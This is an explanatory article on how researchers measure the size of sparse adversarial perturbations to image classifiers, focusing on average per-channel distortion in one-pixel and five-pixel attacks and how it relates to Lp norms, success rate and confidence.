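# Average per-pixel distortion as a measure of the cost of sparse adversarial attacks on images

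## What is measured when an image is altered to fool a classifier

An image classifier is a program that assigns a label, such as "cat" or "truck", to a picture. An adversarial perturbation is a change to the picture, chosen to make the classifier mislabel it. The US standards agency NIST (2025) lists such changes under evasion attacks in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. In an evasion attack, the attacker alters an input to a trained model so that it stays similar to the original but gets a different prediction. Researchers measure this similarity in several ways, which sometimes give conflicting results.

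Many attacks change nearly every pixel slightly, but sparse attacks change only a few. Researchers often describe the size of a sparse attack's changes by their average distortion, the mean absolute change per colour channel per modified pixel. In *Attacking Convolutional Neural Network using Differential Evolution*, Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2018) altered five pixels in small photographs and reported average distortions of about 15 to 23 out of a possible 255, depending on the network. The meaning of such a figure depends on how computers store images and on what the attacker was trying to minimise.

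### Pixels, channels and levels

A digital colour image is a grid of pixels. Each pixel holds three numbers, one for each colour channel (red, green and blue). With one byte per number, a channel value is a whole number from 0 (none of that colour) to 255 (full intensity). One step on this scale is called a level.

Much of the research on sparse attacks uses CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 photographs in ten classes. Each photograph is 32 pixels wide and 32 high, which makes 1,024 pixels. According to Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, the files store one byte per pixel for each of red, green and blue, so an image has 3,072 channel values. The other common test set is ImageNet, which has larger photographs in 1,000 classes. Experimenters often resize these to 224 by 224, or 50,176 pixels. Five pixels are about 0.5% of a CIFAR-10 image but only about 0.01% of an ImageNet image resized this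 way.

Many papers divide every channel value by 255, so that the scale runs from 0 to 1. Carlini and Wagner (2016) do this in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, and they note that switching a greyscale pixel from full-on to full-off counts as a change of 1.0, not 255. Su and colleagues report distortion in levels on the original 0 to 255 scale, so 20 levels is about 0.078 on the 0 to 1 scale. A reader who compares the two without converting can misjudge the size of a distortion by a factor of 255.

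The 0 to 1 scale also makes it easy to forget rounding. Attack algorithms usually work with decimals, but a stored image holds only whole levels. A change of 0.001 on the 0 to 1 scale is about a quarter of a level, so rounding removes it when the image is saved. *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem* (2019) argues for measuring the distance between the integer images, since those are the ones people look at.

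### What the classifier returns

A neural network classifier computes a raw score, or logit, for every class. The softmax function then raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of the results, which gives positive numbers that add up to 1. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and frog become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the classifier predicts "cat". Researchers treat these outputs as probabilities, although the softmax formula doesn't guarantee that predictions with an output of 0.67 are right 67% of the time.

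The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score among the other classes. In the example, the margin computed on the logits is 1. An attack succeeds once the margin drops below zero, and the images whose margin is exactly zero form the decision boundary.

An untargeted attack aims for any wrong label. A targeted attack aims for one wrong label chosen in advance, which is harder. In the example, "dog" is one unit of score away and "frog" is two. Success rates for the two kinds of attack can differ widely. In *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017) changed a single pixel in images from a modified CIFAR-10 test set and tried to reach each of the nine wrong classes in turn. Against one of their networks, the All Convolutional Network, 19.82% of the targeted attempts succeeded. In the same runs, 68.71% of the images reached at least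 one wrong class, which the researchers counted as untargeted success.

The choice of target matters even among targeted attacks. Carlini and Wagner report results for a wrong class chosen at random, the easiest wrong class and the hardest.

### Four norms on a three-pixel image

To see how researchers size a perturbation, take an image of just three pixels and alter it slightly.

| Pixel | Original (red, green, blue) | Altered | Change in levels |
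|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200, 120, 40 | 212, 120, 36 | +12, 0, −4 |
| 2 | 90, 90, 90 | 90, 90, 90 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 3 | 10, 60, 250 | 10, 63, 250 | 0, +3, 0 |

The perturbation is the last column, nine numbers of which six are zero. Four measures reduce it to a single figure:

- L0 is the number of changes. Two pixels differ, or three channel values.
- L1 is the sum of the absolute changes: 12 + 4 + 3 = 19 levels.
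- L2 is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of squares: √(144 + 16 + 9) = 13 levels.
- L-infinity is the largest single change: 12 levels.

On the 0 to 1 scale, L1, L2 and L-infinity become 0.075, 0.051 and 0.047, while L0 does not change. Some papers mistakenly call L2 the "root-mean-square" distance. A root-mean-square divides the sum of squares by the number of values before taking the root, which here would give 4.3 instead of 13 on the original scale.

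L1, L2 and L-infinity belong to one family. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, give the general formula, which raises each absolute change to the power p, adds up the results, and takes the p-th root. For the toy image, this gives 12.05 at p = 4 and approaches 12, the L-infinity value, as p grows, because the largest change dominates the sum. L0 is called a norm but is not strictly one, because doubling every change does not change its value.

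Researchers can measure a perturbation using Lp norms with values of p other than 1, 2 and infinity. Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026), in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, note that most researchers default to these three values without further investigation. In their experiments, values of p between 1.3 and 1.5 gave the best balance between sparsity and smoothness in the perturbations.

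The norms differ in how they respond to the concentration of a change. If the attacker spreads the same 19 levels over all nine channel values, with 2 levels in eight of them and 3 in the last, L1 is still 19. L2 falls from 13 to 6.4 and L-infinity from 12 to 3, while L0 rises to three pixels. L0 does not depend on the size of a change, so a change of one level adds as much to it as a change of 255.

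L0 is also ambiguous because, as the toy image shows, it can count either pixels or channel values. Carlini and Wagner count pixels, treating a pixel as changed if any of its three colour values differs. Croce and Hein (2019) do the same in *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*. Sharif and colleagues informally describe L0 as a number of pixels, but they give its maximum for a 32 by 32 image as 3,072, so their figures count channel values.

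Whether a budget counts pixels or channel values affects how successful an attack appears. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *Sparse-RS*, ran their attack with both kinds of budget and warn that the two settings are not directly comparable. A CIFAR-10 network trained to withstand L1 attacks misclassified 81.0% of the test images when the attacker could change 24 pixels, but 38.3% when the attacker could change 24 channel values. Twenty-four pixels contain 72 channel values, so the attacker with the pixel budget could change up to three times as many values.

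### Dense and sparse attacks

A dense attack changes most or all of the pixels, usually by very little. Carlini and Wagner made a network misclassify ImageNet photographs by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, a difference of one level that nobody could see. A sparse attack changes very few pixels but may change them drastically. In an example from Croce and Hein, the attack altered only 0.04% of the pixels, but those pixels are plainly visible.

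Which kind of change is bigger depends on the norm. The table below compares two changes to a CIFAR-10 image. The first changes every channel value by one level. The second changes one pixel by 123 levels in each channel, the average distortion that Su and colleagues report for their one-pixel attack on the All Convolutional Network.

| Measure | Every value by 1 level | One pixel by 123 levels per channel |
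|---|---|---|
| L0 (pixels) | 1,024 | 1 |
| L1 | 3,072 | 369 |
| L2 | 55.4 | 213 |
| L-infinity | 1 | 123 |

By L0 and L1 the dense change is much the larger. By L2 and L-infinity the sparse one is.

Sparse attacks also differ in whether they try to keep each change small. In the setting that *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) studies, the attacker may change up to a fixed number of pixels to any value, and so has no reason to keep the changes small. Croce and colleagues' Sparse-RS sets every channel of an altered pixel to either 0 or 255. If it picks between the two at random, the expected change is 127.5 levels whatever the original colour, because a value v moves by either v or 255 − v, and these average 127.5. The five-pixel attack, by contrast, includes the size of the colour change in the quantity it minimises, and its average distortions are far lower. A high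 average distortion may therefore reflect the attack's design more than the classifier, and it does not show that smaller changes would have failed.

### What a "cost" figure may stand for

Papers on sparse attacks use "cost" in several senses, including how visible the change is and how much of the image the attacker has to alter. Su and colleagues use both senses in the five-pixel paper. They offer average distortion as a measure of cost because, they say, a high value makes the change more likely to be noticed. Elsewhere in the paper, they treat cost as rising with the number of modified pixels, which gives the one-pixel attack the lowest possible cost. But that attack changes its one pixel by more than a hundred levels, so its cost is high if cost means visibility.

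The visibility of a change and its extent can't substitute for each other. Visibility matters most if the attacker hopes to slip an image past a human reviewer. Extent may matter more for physical objects. Croce and Hein compare sparse perturbations to a sticker on a refrigerator or dirt on a windshield, which people can see but don't find suspicious. These numbers may not reflect visibility, since Sharif and colleagues found that a small norm is neither necessary nor sufficient for two images to look alike. In the one-pixel paper, Su and colleagues avoid Lp norms because of doubts about how well they measure perception. Average distortion does little to avoid this problem, because it is an L1 norm divided by the number of channel values.

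Cost can also mean the distance from the image to the decision boundary, which depends on the classifier rather than on any viewer. Croce and Hein define the minimal adversarial perturbation as the step from an image to the closest point that the classifier labels differently. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) lists the average of this minimum distance as one common definition of robustness. The other definition it gives is the classifier's worst-case performance when the perturbation stays within a fixed budget.

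The distance from a given image to a given boundary depends on the norm. Suppose that only two channel values matter, that the margin is 3, and that it falls by 0.3 for every level added to the first value and by 0.1 for every level added to the second. Adding 10 levels to the first value reaches the boundary with the smallest L1 distance, 10. Adding 9 levels to the first and 3 to the second gives the smallest L2 distance, about 9.5. Adding 7.5 levels to both gives the smallest L-infinity distance, 7.5.

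An attack can only give an upper bound on the distance from an image to the decision boundary. If it finds a perturbation that works, the boundary is no further away than the size of that perturbation, but may be much closer. The bound is tighter when the attack searches more thoroughly for smaller perturbations. Sparse-RS does not search for them, because it is designed to use its whole allowance of pixels and colour range.

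A fourth measure is computing effort, which can't be determined from the altered image. It is usually counted in queries, where one query is one submission of an image to the model. Queries suit black-box attacks, in which the attacker sees only the model's outputs. White-box attackers know the model's internals and can compute gradients, which measure how the output changes with each channel value, so their effort includes backward passes as well as forward ones. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* counts a backward pass as two forward passes. By that count, its attack uses the equivalent of 30,000 forward passes per image at 10,000 steps, compared with up to 70,000 for the standard ensemble of attacks it is meant to replace.

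Effort and distortion are easy to confuse because papers sometimes report them side by side. The one-pixel paper lists the average number of evaluations and the average distortion in the same table. Of the classifiers attacked, Network in Network took the fewest evaluations, 12,400, with an average distortion of 133 levels. The All Convolutional Network took 16,000 evaluations, but the average distortion was lower, at 123 levels. An attacker can also trade one for the other. Croce and colleagues use the full budget because they expect larger perturbations to reach a wrong label sooner. With 150 pixels to alter, Sparse-RS fooled one ImageNet network on every image that the network had originally classified correctly, using an average of 171 queries and a median of 25.

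## Computing the average distortion per channel per pixel

### From a pixel limit to a "cost" column

Su and colleagues began reporting average distortion in the one-pixel paper because their attack limits how many pixels change but not how much their colour changes. Most earlier attacks limited the length of the perturbation. The one-pixel attack instead maximises the probability of the target class while altering at most d pixels, with d equal to 1 in the main experiments and 3 or 5 in others. The researchers chose a pixel limit because they expected changes to fewer pixels to be harder to notice.

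They attacked three networks that classify CIFAR-10 photographs (the All Convolutional Network, Network in Network and VGG16) and one that classifies ImageNet photographs (BVLC AlexNet). The average distortions were 123, 133, 145 and 158 levels, in that order. For comparison, setting each channel to 0 or 255 at random gives an expected change of 127.5 levels, which three of the four averages exceed. A channel with an original value of v can change by at most the larger of v and 255 − v, so a mid-grey channel can change by at most 128. An average of 158 is therefore possible only if the attacked channels tended to start out dark or bright, or if the calculation included values outside the valid range.

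The average distortions also differ between versions of the paper. An earlier version lists 100, 114, 115 and 101 levels for the same four networks. The average numbers of evaluations for the All Convolutional Network and Network in Network are the same in both versions, but the distortions are not. Anyone who quotes a one-pixel average should therefore give the version.

The five-pixel paper, which appeared as a preprint in 2018 and in a journal in 2019, has a column headed "Cost" beside success rate and confidence. Su and colleagues explain that the column holds the average distortion per channel per pixel. They also put a related quantity into the search itself. The five-pixel attack minimises

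F = 0.25 P + 0.75 C, with C = (R + G + B) / 256,

where P is the probability of the true class and R, G and B are the changes to the three colour channels. With these weights, lowering P by 0.3 makes up for raising C by 0.1, which corresponds to 25.6 levels of added colour change. The researchers settled on the weights by experiment, after finding that a heavier weight on P made the cost rise drastically. On CIFAR-10 the attack's average distortion was about 19 levels, while the one-pixel attack, which has no such term, averaged 123 or more.

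### Why the average covers only the modified pixels

Averaging over the whole image would make most sparse changes look negligible. If an attack changes one pixel of a CIFAR-10 image by 123 levels in each channel, the total change is 369 levels. Dividing by all 3,072 channel values gives an average of 0.12 levels, even though each channel of the attacked pixel has changed by almost half of the available range.

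The whole-image average also shrinks as images get larger. The AlexNet images measure 227 by 227 pixels and have 154,587 channel values. A one-pixel change of 158 levels per channel comes to 0.003 levels averaged over all of them. The pixel changes more than in the CIFAR-10 example, but the whole-image average is 39 times smaller. Dividing by the number of modified pixels instead makes the result independent of image size.

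The average distortion doesn't depend on how many pixels the attacker altered, so an average of 20 levels could describe five pixels or five hundred. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) makes a related objection to the L-infinity norm, calling it a "reasonable but arbitrary choice". It argues that, for a human observer, the magnitude of a perturbation depends on the number of changing pixels as well as on the largest change. The same objection applies to average distortion, so a reader also needs the number of modified pixels.

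### The calculation

For one image, the procedure is as follows:

1. Load the original and the altered image as whole levels from 0 to 255, and subtract the original from the altered image, channel by channel.
2. Take the absolute value of every difference.
3. Add up the absolute values.
4. Count the pixels in which at least one channel differs, and call this number k.
5. Divide the sum by 3k.

Written as a formula, the average distortion of one image is

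D = (sum of |altered − original|) / 3k.

The last step is to average D over all images on which the attack succeeded.

In the three-pixel image from the previous section, the absolute changes add up to 19 levels and two pixels differ, so D = 19 / 6 = 3.17 levels. Other denominators give quite different results for the same perturbation:

| The sum of 19 levels divided by | Result in levels |
|---|---|
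| All 9 channel values in the image | 2.11 |
| The 6 channel values in modified pixels (average distortion) | 3.17 |
| The 3 channel values that changed | 6.33 |
| The 2 modified pixels | 9.50 |

Any of these could reasonably be called an "average change", but the largest is 4.5 times the smallest, so a figure is hard to interpret without knowing its denominator.

To average over images, we can also either compute D for each image and take the mean, or pool the images by adding up all their changes and dividing by the total number of channel values in modified pixels. The two methods give the same result if every image has the same number of modified pixels, but may differ otherwise. Suppose an attack changes one pixel by 120 levels per channel in one image, and five pixels by 20 levels per channel in another. The mean of the two averages is 70 levels, while pooling gives 660 levels over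 18 channel values, or 36.7. The mean of the averages weights every image equally, while pooling gives more weight to images with more modified pixels.

Averaging over networks raises the same issue. Su and colleagues give a figure of 19.23 levels for CIFAR-10, which is the plain mean of their results for three networks (20.44, 14.28 and 22.98). Weighting each network by its number of successful attacks would give 18.9. The difference is small here because the success rates are similar.

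### The relation to the L1 norm

The sum in step 3 is the L1 norm of the perturbation, so

D = L1 / 3k.

For a fixed number of modified pixels, average distortion is the L1 norm divided by a constant, which is 3 for a one-pixel attack and 15 for a five-pixel attack. Both measures therefore rank perturbations of the same number of pixels in the same order, and an attack that minimises one minimises the other. Average distortion also shares any weakness of L1 as a measure of similarity. For instance, *How Much Do ℓ₁ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) notes that an L1 budget determines how much an attacker may change but not how the attack distributes the change. The same is true of a budget for average distortion when the number of modified pixels is fixed.

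If k varies, D depends on the ratio of L1 to the pixel count L0, so it can fall when the perturbation grows. In the example of the pixel that changed by 123 levels in each channel, suppose that the attacker also changes one channel of a second pixel by a single level, which nobody looking at the image would notice. L1 rises from 369 to 370, but k doubles, so D drops from 123 to 61.7 levels.

Because of this, D is not a norm when k varies. Under a norm, the size of the sum of two perturbations cannot exceed the sum of their sizes. Suppose one perturbation changes one pixel by 100 levels per channel and another pixel by 1 level per channel, so D = 50.5. A second perturbation reverses the one-level change and has D = 1. Their sum leaves only the 100-level change, so D = 100, which exceeds 50.5 + 1 = 51.5.

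This can distort a comparison even when attackers don't exploit it deliberately. In *A Black-box Adversarial Attack Strategy with Adjustable Sparsity and Generalizability* (2020), an example attack may change each value by up to 128 levels when it alters 10 pixels, but by only 10 levels when it may alter all of them. The average distortion of the all-pixel version can't exceed 10 levels, whatever the classifier. If the 10-pixel version averaged 60 levels, much of the gap would come from the limits the experimenters set.

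### One pixel, five pixels and all pixels compared

The choice of measure affects how three perturbations of a 32 by 32 colour image compare. The first changes one pixel by 123 levels per channel, the one-pixel average for the All Convolutional Network. The second changes five pixels by 20.44 levels per channel, the five-pixel average for the same type of network. The third is dense and changes every channel value by 8 levels, the limit that *DeepSearch* (Zhang, Pal Chowdhury and Christakis, 2019) set for the attacks it compared. The table assumes that all changes within a perturbation are equally large.

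| Measure | One pixel at 123 | Five pixels at 20.44 | All 1,024 pixels at 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distortion (levels) | 123 | 20.44 | 8 |
| L-infinity (levels) | 123 | 20.44 | 8 |
| L1 (levels) | 369 | 306.6 | 24,576 |
| Average over all channel values (levels) | 0.12 | 0.10 | 8 |
| L2 (0 to 1 scale) | 0.84 | 0.31 | 1.74 |
| L0 (pixels) | 1 | 5 | 1,024 |

The one-pixel change has the largest average distortion and the dense change the smallest. The dense change has the largest L1 distance, followed by the one-pixel change and then the five-pixel change. L2 gives the same order as L1, but with much smaller gaps. The dense change is 67 times as large as the one-pixel change by L1 and only about twice as large by L2. The one-pixel change alters the fewest pixels.

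The measures differ because they depend differently on the number of changed values. When all changes are equal in size, L1 is 3kD, L2 is √(3k) · D, and L-infinity is D. Changing more pixels by the same amount therefore increases L1 proportionally, increases L2 more slowly, and leaves the average distortion unchanged.

This also determines how small a dense change must be to match the one-pixel change. By average distortion, a dense change is smaller if it is below 123 levels. By L2, the two match at 3.8 levels, so changing every value by 3 levels counts as less than the one-pixel change, and by 4 levels as more. By L1, they match at 0.12 levels, a change too small to store in an image.

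Average distortion falls from 123 levels in the one-pixel attack to 20.44 in the five-pixel attack, a factor of six. Most of this drop comes from dividing a similar total by five times as many pixels. The total change, L1, falls by only 17%, from 369 to 306.6 levels, so the sixfold drop is not all due to the five-pixel attack including colour change in the quantity it minimises. Spreading the change over more pixels may still make it harder to see, which is the reason Su and colleagues give for using five pixels instead of one.

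The L1 values in the table hold even if the changes are unequal, because L1 depends only on the total. The L2 values are minimums, because for a given total, L2 is smallest when every value changes equally. The actual L2 of a five-pixel perturbation with this average could therefore be well above 0.31. The L-infinity values are also minimums, because the largest change can't be smaller than the average.

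Real images can produce such reversals too. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, lists pairs of handwritten digits that belong to different classes but lie close together. The closest pair by L0, a 3 and a 7, differs in 63 pixels and has an L1 distance of 35.0 on the 0 to 1 scale. The closest pair by L1, a 7 and a 9, differs in 91 pixels but has an L1 distance of only 19.9. These are greyscale images with one channel, so the average change per modified pixel is L1 divided by L0, which comes to about 142 levels for the first pair and 56 for the second. The pair with fewer differing pixels has the greater distortion by both L1 and the average.

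### Errors and unstated choices

Su and colleagues define average distortion as the average modification on the three colour channels of the attacked pixel. This definition leaves open several choices that anyone reproducing the value has to make, and some of them change the result considerably.

The average distortion uses the absolute value of each change, because increases and decreases would otherwise cancel. A pixel whose three channels change by +60, −60 and 0 levels has a signed average of zero, although its colour has changed, and the correct average distortion is 40. For the three-pixel image, the signed changes add up to 11 instead of 19, and average 1.83 levels instead of 3.17. The one-pixel definition does not mention absolute values, but the researchers very likely used them, since averages of 123 to 158 levels would be hard to reach if brighter and darker changes cancelled.

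A programming error can have the opposite effect. Image files usually load as unsigned 8-bit integers, which can't represent negative numbers. In many programming environments, subtracting 40 from 36 in this format gives 252 instead of −4, because the result wraps around. For the three-pixel image, this error would raise the sum from 19 to 267 levels and the average from 3.17 to 44.5. Converting both images to a signed format before subtracting avoids the problem.

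The definition of cost also leaves the number of pixels in the denominator unclear. In the five-pixel paper, Su and colleagues kept the one-pixel definition, which refers to "the single pixel attacked", although their attack modifies five. If they divided the total change by all 15 channel values, a cost of 20.44 corresponds to an L1 of 306.6 levels, as in the table above. If they divided it by only three, L1 would be 61.3 levels, and the average per channel per pixel would be 4.1. Division by 15 is a much more natural reading, because elsewhere in the paper they describe the cost as an average "per channel per pixel".

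The formula for C in the search is also incomplete, because each candidate contains five sets of red, green and blue values and the formula shows only one. If each channel changed by 20.44 levels, C would be 0.24 for one pixel and 1.20 for all five. The paper calls both C and its reported result a "cost", but neither of these values is on the same scale as the reported one.

Differences in scale cause larger errors, and some papers use scales other than levels or 0 to 1. Burkard and Lagesse (2019), in *Can Intelligent Hyperparameter Selection Improve Resistance to Adversarial Examples?*, scale pixel values to run from −0.5 to 0.5. The range is still 1, so multiplying a difference by 255 converts it to levels. If the values run from −1 to 1, the range is 2 and the factor is 127.5. Many image classifiers also subtract a mean from each channel and divide by that channel's standard deviation.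 The subtraction does not affect differences, but the division does, and the conversion factor may then differ between red, green and blue. It is safest to undo such scaling before comparing the images.

A five-pixel attack may also modify fewer than five pixels. Each candidate in the search is a list of five entries, each with a position and a colour, and two entries can have the same position unless the program checks for duplicates. With random positions, this happens for about 1% of candidates on a 32 by 32 image. It may become more common as the search concentrates on pixels to which the classifier is sensitive. *Sparse vs Contiguous Adversarial Pixel Perturbations in Multimodal Models* (2024) uses the same encoding for an attack with N pixels and does not constrain their positions.

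When two entries share a position, only four pixels change, so the right denominator is 12 instead of 15. Dividing by 15 understates the average by 20%. An entry can also specify a colour that the pixel already has, which leaves the pixel unchanged. An attack that penalises colour change is pushed towards such entries. If only three of the five pixels had changed, a reported average of 20.44 would correspond to 34.1 levels per channel per modified pixel. In all these cases, the right k is the number of modified pixels counted in the final images, which is smaller than the pixel limit in the attack's settings.

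Dividing by three gives all three channels of a modified pixel equal weight, whether or not they changed. If an attack changes only the blue channel of one pixel, by 90 levels, D is 30. D is also 30 if the attack changes every channel of that pixel by 30 levels. The largest possible change to a single channel, 255 levels, gives an average of only 85.

The choice of divisor matters most for attacks that limit the number of changed channel values instead of pixels, such as one version of Sparse-RS. Suppose such an attack sets each chosen value to 0 or 255, with an average change of 127.5 levels. If it changes all three channels of each chosen pixel, D is 127.5. If it changes only one channel of each pixel, D is 42.5, even though the average change per changed value is the same. Dividing by the number of changed channel values would give 127.5 in both cases. A paper could report both averages,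 but it should compare attacks using the same one.

The distortion can be computed from the colour values before or after clipping. Both attacks by Su and colleagues draw their starting colours from a normal distribution with a mean of 128 and a standard deviation of 127, so about 32% of the draws fall below 0 or above 255. Later candidates can also fall outside this range, because the search creates a new candidate by adding a scaled difference between two others to a third. For example, with a scale factor of 0.5 and colour values of 200, 250 and 50, the new value is 200 + 0.5 × (250 − 50) = 300.

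An image file can't store a channel value of 300, so the program has to clip it to 255 or handle it in some other way. If the original value was 100, the change is 200 levels before clipping and 155 after. Su and colleagues state in the five-pixel paper that the modified values stay between 0 and 255. The one-pixel paper does not specify how the attack handles out-of-range values, or whether the average uses values from before or after clipping. The calculation should use the clipped values, since the classifier and the viewer both receive the stored image.

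Rounding has a smaller effect on the sum. It moves each value by at most half a level, so it can change D by at most 0.5 for a given k. That hardly matters for an average of 20 levels, but it is about a fifth of the 2.36 levels that the five-pixel attack averaged in one ImageNet experiment. Rounding can have a larger effect on k, because a pixel whose changes all round to zero should no longer count as modified.

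The file format can matter even more. Saving the altered image as a JPEG slightly changes many of its pixels, because the format discards detail. The number of modified pixels then rises from five to perhaps several hundred, and the average falls sharply. A comparison should use a lossless format such as PNG, or take both images directly from memory after rounding and clipping.

The average also depends on how failed attacks are counted. After a failed run, some programs may return the candidate perturbation that did not change the label as intended, and others may return the original image. Suppose that an attack succeeds on 71.86% of images, with an average distortion of 20.44 levels on those images. If the failures count as zeros, the overall average drops to 14.7 levels, and the attack seems to need less distortion because it sometimes fails.

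In the one-pixel paper, Su and colleagues describe their figure as the distortion required "to produce adversarial images", which suggests that they averaged over successful attacks only. In the five-pixel paper, they explicitly restrict confidence to successful attacks but do not state the same restriction for average distortion. Zhang and colleagues are clearer about a related measure, since their formula pairs each original image with an adversarial example, which a failed attack does not produce.

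Targeted attacks also require a choice between averaging over successful perturbations and averaging over images, because one image can yield several successes, up to nine in the one-pixel experiments. The one-sentence definition does not specify which mean to use. Suppose an attack succeeds for eight target classes on one image, with an average distortion of 60 levels, and for a single class on another, with a distortion of 200 levels. The mean is 75.6 levels over the nine successful perturbations but 130 over the two images. Averaging over perturbations gives more weight to images that are easy to attack.

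Researchers face a similar choice when they combine several attacks. According to *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*, the current standard for evaluating pixel-sparse robustness is sparse-AutoAttack, an ensemble of two gradient-based attacks and Sparse-RS. It counts an image as broken if any of the three succeeds, which is enough to compute a success rate. To compute an average distortion, researchers would also need a rule for choosing a perturbation when more than one attack succeeds, such as taking the one with the smallest L1 norm.

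### Related measures with similar names

Other papers use the word "distortion" for quantities that can't replace the average per channel per modified pixel. In *GreedyFool* (2020), a pixel's distortion is a number between 0 and 1 that represents how visible a change to that pixel would be. The attack uses a map of these numbers to help choose which pixels to alter, so a pixel can have a high distortion before the attack changes it.

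Burkard and Lagesse used an L2 attack by Carlini and Wagner on handwritten digits. The attack modifies every pixel at least slightly, so the percentage of modified pixels is always 100% and does not measure the attack's strength. They therefore counted only pixels whose change exceeded a threshold, and tried thresholds from 5% to 40%. If 5% refers to the full range of 255 levels, a pixel has to change by more than 12.75 levels to count, which would exclude every change in the three-pixel image.

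The same idea could make average distortion less sensitive to tiny changes. A researcher could average only the changes above a threshold and count only the pixels that contain them. In the earlier example, where a one-level change to a second pixel reduced the average from 123 to 61.7 levels, a threshold of 5 levels would restore it to 123. But the result would then depend on the threshold, because a higher threshold excludes more small changes and so tends to raise the average for the same image.

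Burkard and Lagesse also considered the average percentage change per pixel over the whole image, but rejected it because it behaved the same way as L2 and added no useful information. They found this for their dense attack. For the three perturbations in the table above, the whole-image average and L2 rank the perturbations in the same order but give very different ratios between them.

Zhang and colleagues report an "average distortion rate". For each image, they divide the L-infinity norm of the perturbation by the L-infinity norm of the original, then average over images. They compute a second rate in the same way using the L2 norm. For the three-pixel image, the L-infinity rate is 12 / 250, or 4.8%, and the L2 rate is 13 / 383, or 3.4%.

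Such a rate depends on the brightness of the original. A change of 8 levels gives an L-infinity rate of 3.1% if the image's brightest value is 255, but 6.3% if it is 128. The average distortion in levels is the same for both images. Converting a percentage of the image into levels therefore requires the original image.

The two rates can also rank attacks differently. On ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues compared their own attack, DeepSearch, with an existing one, the Simple Blackbox Attack. DeepSearch had a lower L-infinity rate (1.50% against 3.15%) but a higher L2 rate (3.05% against 0.67%). One would expect this if the Simple Blackbox Attack makes larger changes to far fewer values.

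Some papers on sparse attacks do report an average over the whole image. *XSPA* (2026) describes an attack on models that process both images and text, in which the altered pixels form an X. It reports the mean absolute error over the full image, the percentage of changed pixels and the largest single change. From the first two of these, a reader can recover the average distortion:

average over modified pixels = average over the whole image / share of pixels modified.

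For the one-pixel change on a CIFAR-10 image, the average over modified pixels is 0.12 / (1 / 1,024), which again gives 123 levels, apart from rounding. The XSPA attack changed 1.04% of the pixels, so its average over modified pixels is about 96 times its average over the whole image.

A similar conversion works for the peak signal-to-noise ratio, which depends on the mean squared change over the image. *XSPA* reports an average of 34.17 decibels, which corresponds to a root-mean-square change of about 5 levels per channel value. Because the changes are squared, dividing by the square root of the share of modified pixels gives the root-mean-square change within those pixels, roughly 49 levels. A root-mean-square is never smaller than the mean absolute change, so the average distortion in the modified pixels of a typical image would be at most about 49 levels. The same perturbation therefore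 looks about ten times larger when the calculation leaves out unchanged pixels.

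## Reading success rate, confidence and distortion together

Average distortion alone doesn't show whether an attack works. An attack that changes nothing has zero distortion and never fools the classifier. Su and colleagues therefore report three numbers for each run of their five-pixel attack. The success rate is the share of images whose label the attack changes as intended. Confidence is the average probability the classifier gives to the wrong class, over successful attacks only. The third number is the average distortion, which their tables call "cost".

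### How each number can mislead on its own

Average distortion over successful attacks depends on which images the attack fools. Suppose attack A fools only the 50 easiest of 500 images, with an average distortion of 8 levels. Attack B fools the same 50 images at 8 levels and another 300 harder ones at 24 levels. B matches A on every image that A fools, but its average distortion is 21.7 levels, almost three times A's.

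*Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies* (2025) shows this effect in practice, with queries in place of levels. It compares search methods for a one-pixel attack on AlexNet, with a limit of 40,000 queries per image. In successful attacks, a simple random search averaged 561 queries, while differential evolution, the method Su and colleagues use, averaged 3,871. But the random search fooled the network on only 5.9% of the images, against 15.4% for differential evolution. If each failed attack is counted as 40,000 queries, the random search averages 37,673 and differential evolution averages fewer, at 34,420. Distortion has no equally natural value for a failed attack, so readers need to see the success rate alongside the average distortion.

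A success rate without a distortion figure can also mislead. Su and colleagues compare the five-pixel attack with earlier ones in a table that lists success, confidence and the number of pixels, but not distortion. On Network in Network, the one-pixel attack succeeded on 72.85% of the images and the five-pixel attack on 72.30%. On VGG16, the rates were 63.53% and 56.49%. The five-pixel attack had much lower average distortion on these networks, at 14.28 and 22.98 levels, compared with 133 and 145 for the one-pixel attack. Without these figures, the four extra pixels seem to have made the attack worse. Tests that let each changed pixel take any value, like those in *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*, can't reveal such a difference in distortion.

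### Confidence and confidence loss

Confidence is the probability the model gives the wrong class after the attack. Confidence loss is how much the attack lowers the probability of the original class. The table shows two images on which an attack changes the label from "cat" to "dog".

| | "Cat" before | "Cat" after | "Dog" after | Confidence | Confidence loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
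| Image 2 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.10 |

The confidence after the attack is the same in both cases, but the attack had a much larger effect on the first image because the classifier already had low confidence in its prediction for the second.

*Consensus-based optimization* gives an example in which changing two pixels of a photograph changes its label from "cup" to "consommé". The classifier gave "cup" a probability of 27.1% before the attack and "consommé" a probability of 37.3% after it, so the confidence is 37.3% and the confidence loss is at most 27.1 percentage points. The paper notes that a cup and a soup are not far apart in meaning, but it counts every change of label as a success.

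Confidence loss, unlike confidence, can also be measured for failed attacks. If an attack lowers "cat" from 0.95 to 0.50 and raises "dog" to 0.45, the label stays the same but the confidence loss is 0.45. Researchers can therefore average the loss over all images, which avoids the problem of attacks A and B above.

With two classes, the probabilities of the right and wrong class add up to 1, so a reader who knows the starting probability can work out the loss from the confidence. With more classes, the reader can't do this, because the model can predict a wrong class with a probability of 0.45 while the original class has anything from 0 to just under 0.45.

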